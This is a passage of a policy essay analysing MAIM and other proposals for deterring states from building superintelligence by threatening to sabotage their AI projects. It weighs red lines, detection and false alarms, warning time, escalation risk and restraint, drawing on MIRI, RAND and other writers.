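Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, analyse a broader version of MAIM that they call "Threat of Sabotage". In this scenario, countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and development may stay slow either because countries hold back in response or because their projects are actually sabotaged. In Morgan's terms, the threat has deterred a country only if it holds back. Someone who looked only at the pace of AI progress might be unable to tell the two cases apart.

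Barnett and Scher think the regime's stability depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level. They propose improving all three, for example with monitoring agreements modelled on the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory. Countries could also dismantle data centres, as the naval powers scrapped ships under the 1922 Washington treaty. These arrangements would be in place constantly, but much of their value would come from giving a warning more time to work.

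Security is a problem because it has to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. Even if the great powers no longer feared each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already urged a stricter arrangement in a 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an international agreement to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

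This is closer to pure general deterrence than MAIM is. The red line is a physical object and comes well before any dangerous capability, so members could issue warnings while that capability could still be prevented. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that the force behind such a law should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", which fairly describes a standing threat that works. But the essay's main example is compellence. In that example, North Korea has built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, and diplomats tell it to shut the data centre down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons.

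Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky that a moratorium without force behind it would be "toothless". They differ mainly in that they would let states keep developing AI up to the point that would provoke sabotage, and would rely on rivals to threaten each other, whereas he would have a coalition threaten whoever defies the ban.

A coalition could also reduce the conflict between the two roles. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes an article on "Protective Actions" against states that pursue superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Members would agree not to prevent reasonable protective actions by other members, and a review would check for abuse. Members would thus give up in advance the right to deter justified attacks on their own projects, but a nuclear-armed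 state outside the treaty would have made no such commitment.

Some supporters of a treaty think such threats are unnecessary. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence endangers everyone in it so much that, once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". MIRI's drafters want the option of force because some leaders may wrongly believe that they would benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence. The threats are aimed at governments that expect to stay in control of a superintelligence, since a government that expects to be destroyed by it already sees no benefit in building it.

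## The dispute over red lines, detection and warning time, 2025 to 2026

MAIM's standing threat becomes a warning to one particular project when a rival government sees something that alarms it. Most of the criticism since March 2025 concerns what that government would have to see, and whether it would see it early enough to respond without attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja answered many of the critics in September 2025.

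### Where to draw the line

In MIRI's April 2025 essay, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, the first three of which concern the red line. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion, MAIM's main example, is a poor red line because it comes so late and AI companies approach it so gradually.

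Moving the line back to the abilities that would make a recursion possible doesn't help much. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve a good deal after its main training run, through further training and better software around it. A project might therefore cross the line without its own staff expecting it. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other states could monitor more easily. But this would prevent advanced AI altogether, including uses that nobody finds threatening.

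Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Oscar Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

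The power grid is a weaker example than it looks. Perhaps no rival has wanted to attack it so far, and a blackout would be obvious, while outsiders might not recognize a recursion. But the general point seems right, and exact lines also have drawbacks. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a precise line can make a threat more credible but also shows an opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike rigid commitments, and he thinks there are many examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders not acting on theirs.

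Ambiguity probably suits general deterrence better than immediate deterrence. A standing threat can work by making governments uneasy about a whole range of projects, but a warning has to specify what one government must stop, and that government will want to know what it may keep. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they agree that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) would be too vague to be useful. They expect continuing talks between states to make the red lines clearer.

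### What a rival can see

Even a clear line is of little use if a rival cannot tell when a project has crossed it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case for this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are an unreliable guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the Chinese company use much less computing power. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, often at several sites. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information about its progress.

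A government may miss a real bid for superintelligence or see one that isn't there. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 50 large AI projects and one of them is heading for a recursion. An intelligence service has a 90% chance of spotting the real one and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other 49. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so an alarm is right only about 16% of the time. If the service cut its chance of wrongly suspecting each project to 1%, an alarm would be right about 65% of the time, and a state that attacked a data centre because of one would still have about a 35% chance of hitting the wrong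 project.

This is a good reason to keep the warning separate from the sabotage. A government can tolerate being wrong fairly often if it only demands an explanation. But its warnings will lose their effect if it issues too many. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States might mistake a real one for a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja would address poor visibility with inspection and other forms of verification, which states could demand under threat of sabotage. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state would be threatening to punish a rival for crossing a line that it can't monitor until the threat has worked. To avoid the circularity, the state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, which looks a lot like blackmail.

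Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that inspecting AI would tend to expose commercial and military secrets, because civilian and military uses are hard to separate. However, they expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible while companies lead the field and want publicity. Delaney too thinks China can probably follow American developments closely, but that it is harder to predict what they will lead to. If so, spies might report accurately on a project and their government might still not recognize it as a threat.

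### Warning time

Immediate deterrence requires a rival to detect a project some time before it is complete. In that time the rival has to convince itself that the evidence is good and decide what to demand. The other government then has to believe the threat, decide how to respond and stop the work. In 1962, eight days passed between the photographs of the Cuban launch sites and Kennedy's speech, and another six before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

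AI research might move much faster than missile construction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a recursion that speeds up research about tenfold, so that a decade's work takes a year. If a rival learns of the recursion two months late, the developer has already made 20 months of progress at the old pace. It would make nearly five months' more during a crisis as long as the Cuban one.

The table assumes that superintelligence is ten years of research away at the old pace, that the speed-up is constant, and that the rival always finds out two months late.

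| Speed-up | Time to superintelligence | Progress missed, at the old pace | Time left after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 30 times | 4 months | 5 years | 2 months |
| 120 times | 1 month | all 10 years | none |

A real recursion would probably speed up as it went, so a delay at the start would hide less than the table shows and a delay near the end would hide more. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it, which seems fair for the first row. But they also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month", which covers both the first row and the last.

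Governments' beliefs about how much time they have to respond may matter as much as the time itself. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Jason Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that a state is less likely to strike early if it thinks it will have time to respond to a rival's advance. They compare two extremes. If AI's benefits come gradually, the state that is behind loses by attacking and can tolerate not attacking, but it has a much stronger reason to attack first if the benefits come abruptly and bring decisive advantage. They also warn that discoveries made inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible to detect from outside.

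In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment will allow one state to dominate. This would make war less likely, but it would also leave MAIM without a trigger, because a rival would have plenty of time to act but no obvious moment to do so. A sudden leap would provide that moment but leave no time to act. MAIM's warnings seem to depend on a recursion that is distinct enough to notice and slow enough to interrupt, which may well happen but is only one possibility.

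### Would MAIM make war more likely?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, had already criticized MAIM in March 2025. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack its AI projects and decides to attack first.

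Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the proposed talks, escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. They go further than some of their critics in suggesting that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

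This is a reasonable answer about the causes of fear. Arnold's spiral also looks weaker than its nuclear equivalent. A nuclear first strike is tempting because it might destroy the weapons that would otherwise hit the attacker. Wrecking a rival's data centres does not stop its missiles or most of its hackers, so it gives much less protection against retaliatory sabotage. But the RAND objection is harder to dismiss on preparations. Under MAIM, states would prepare to attack each other's AI projects and leave their own exposed, and a nervous government could misread either.

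In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that fear of a rival's AGI does not warrant preemptive attacks. He doubts that AI would make a disarming first strike possible. He also warns against assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because on that assumption the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once.

### Who would cross a well-known line?

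Fearon's selection effect creates a further difficulty. States that enter a crisis tend to have already taken the visible threats into account. Fearon developed the idea for military crises, and extending it to AI is an inference. If states had clearly announced that they would sabotage any recursion, a government that started one anyway would probably have expected the threat and would learn little from hearing it repeated. It might have hardened its data centres, or concluded that its rivals were bluffing or that the prize was worth the risk.

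A well-publicized red line should therefore produce fewer crises than a vague one, but those that occur will be harder to resolve. Warnings ought to work better in crises over a vague line, because the other side learns something new from them. As in Venezuela in 1903, a government that expected no resistance can be willing to back down when it meets some. Small acts of sabotage could also give a rival new information if it had doubted that anyone would attack.

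The effect would be weaker if nobody had made a deliberate choice. A company might cross a line in small steps without its government having weighed the consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone always misses the message. A warning could still help with a government that had missed or misunderstood the standing threat.

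Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as it would by stopping the project itself. Unless the sabotage does further damage, the state may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking the worst attacks. If it refused all talks and inspections, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger action. But they don't think a state that expected such a response would go ahead regardless, and this last claim is the one about general deterrence.

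Sabotage that stops a determined state is prevention, and it can succeed even after deterrence has failed. Its success then depends on how much damage the attackers can do, not on whether their threats are credible. Abecassis doubts the damage would be great, because developers can go back to a saved copy of a model from before an attack, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a delay at most, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers do without the largest data centres. A delay might still be very valuable if people used it to make AI safer or to reach an agreement.

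Delaney is the only one of these writers to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. All three are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%.

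The second step of the 25% estimate assumes that attacks have already happened, so the estimate doesn't really measure whether deterrence works. If the United States then gave in, that would be compellence. Delaney separately mentions that the United States might choose not to race, or not to race visibly, if it thought the attacks likely and expected to back down. That would be general deterrence, which the 25% doesn't measure.

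### What governments have said

No government appears to have declared an AI red line and publicly threatened to attack a project that crosses it. None of the writers in this debate names a government that has, though such threats could have been made in private. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Early in 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

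Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but they are predicting a future threat.

### Showing restraint instead

Some critics would instead reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, while each keeps up with the other and makes its AI industry harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against AI-enabled weapons. Both plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

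Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so make a preventive war less likely. The difficulty is that an aggressive government would make the same promise. Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth G to such a government, and it has spent S on looking peaceful. Once it has the power, it gets G − S if it breaks the promise and −S if it keeps it. The money is gone either way, so it spends S, waits and then breaks the promise. A penalty K that applies only if it breaks the promise is more useful, because the promise is credible when K is greater than G.

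But G could be enormous, and a penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a state with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government's intentions can also change, especially once domination becomes possible, which they call the type shift problem. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. More ordinary measures include giving Congress more say over first strikes and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules AI models are trained to follow.

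They concede that none of the ordinary measures would be enough alone, but a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give a state decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then use that power against the rival. The rival would put the overall danger at 10%. If it would go to war at anything above 8%, measures that cut the 40% to 20% would bring the danger down to 5% and avert the war.

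Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence. Patell and Guest criticize them for not considering whether states could build such trust. The more restraint reassured rivals, the less credible MAIM's threats would be, since a reassured rival has less reason to risk an attack. Restraint would not reduce the danger that a state loses control of its own system, and rivals who feared that would still have a reason for sabotage.
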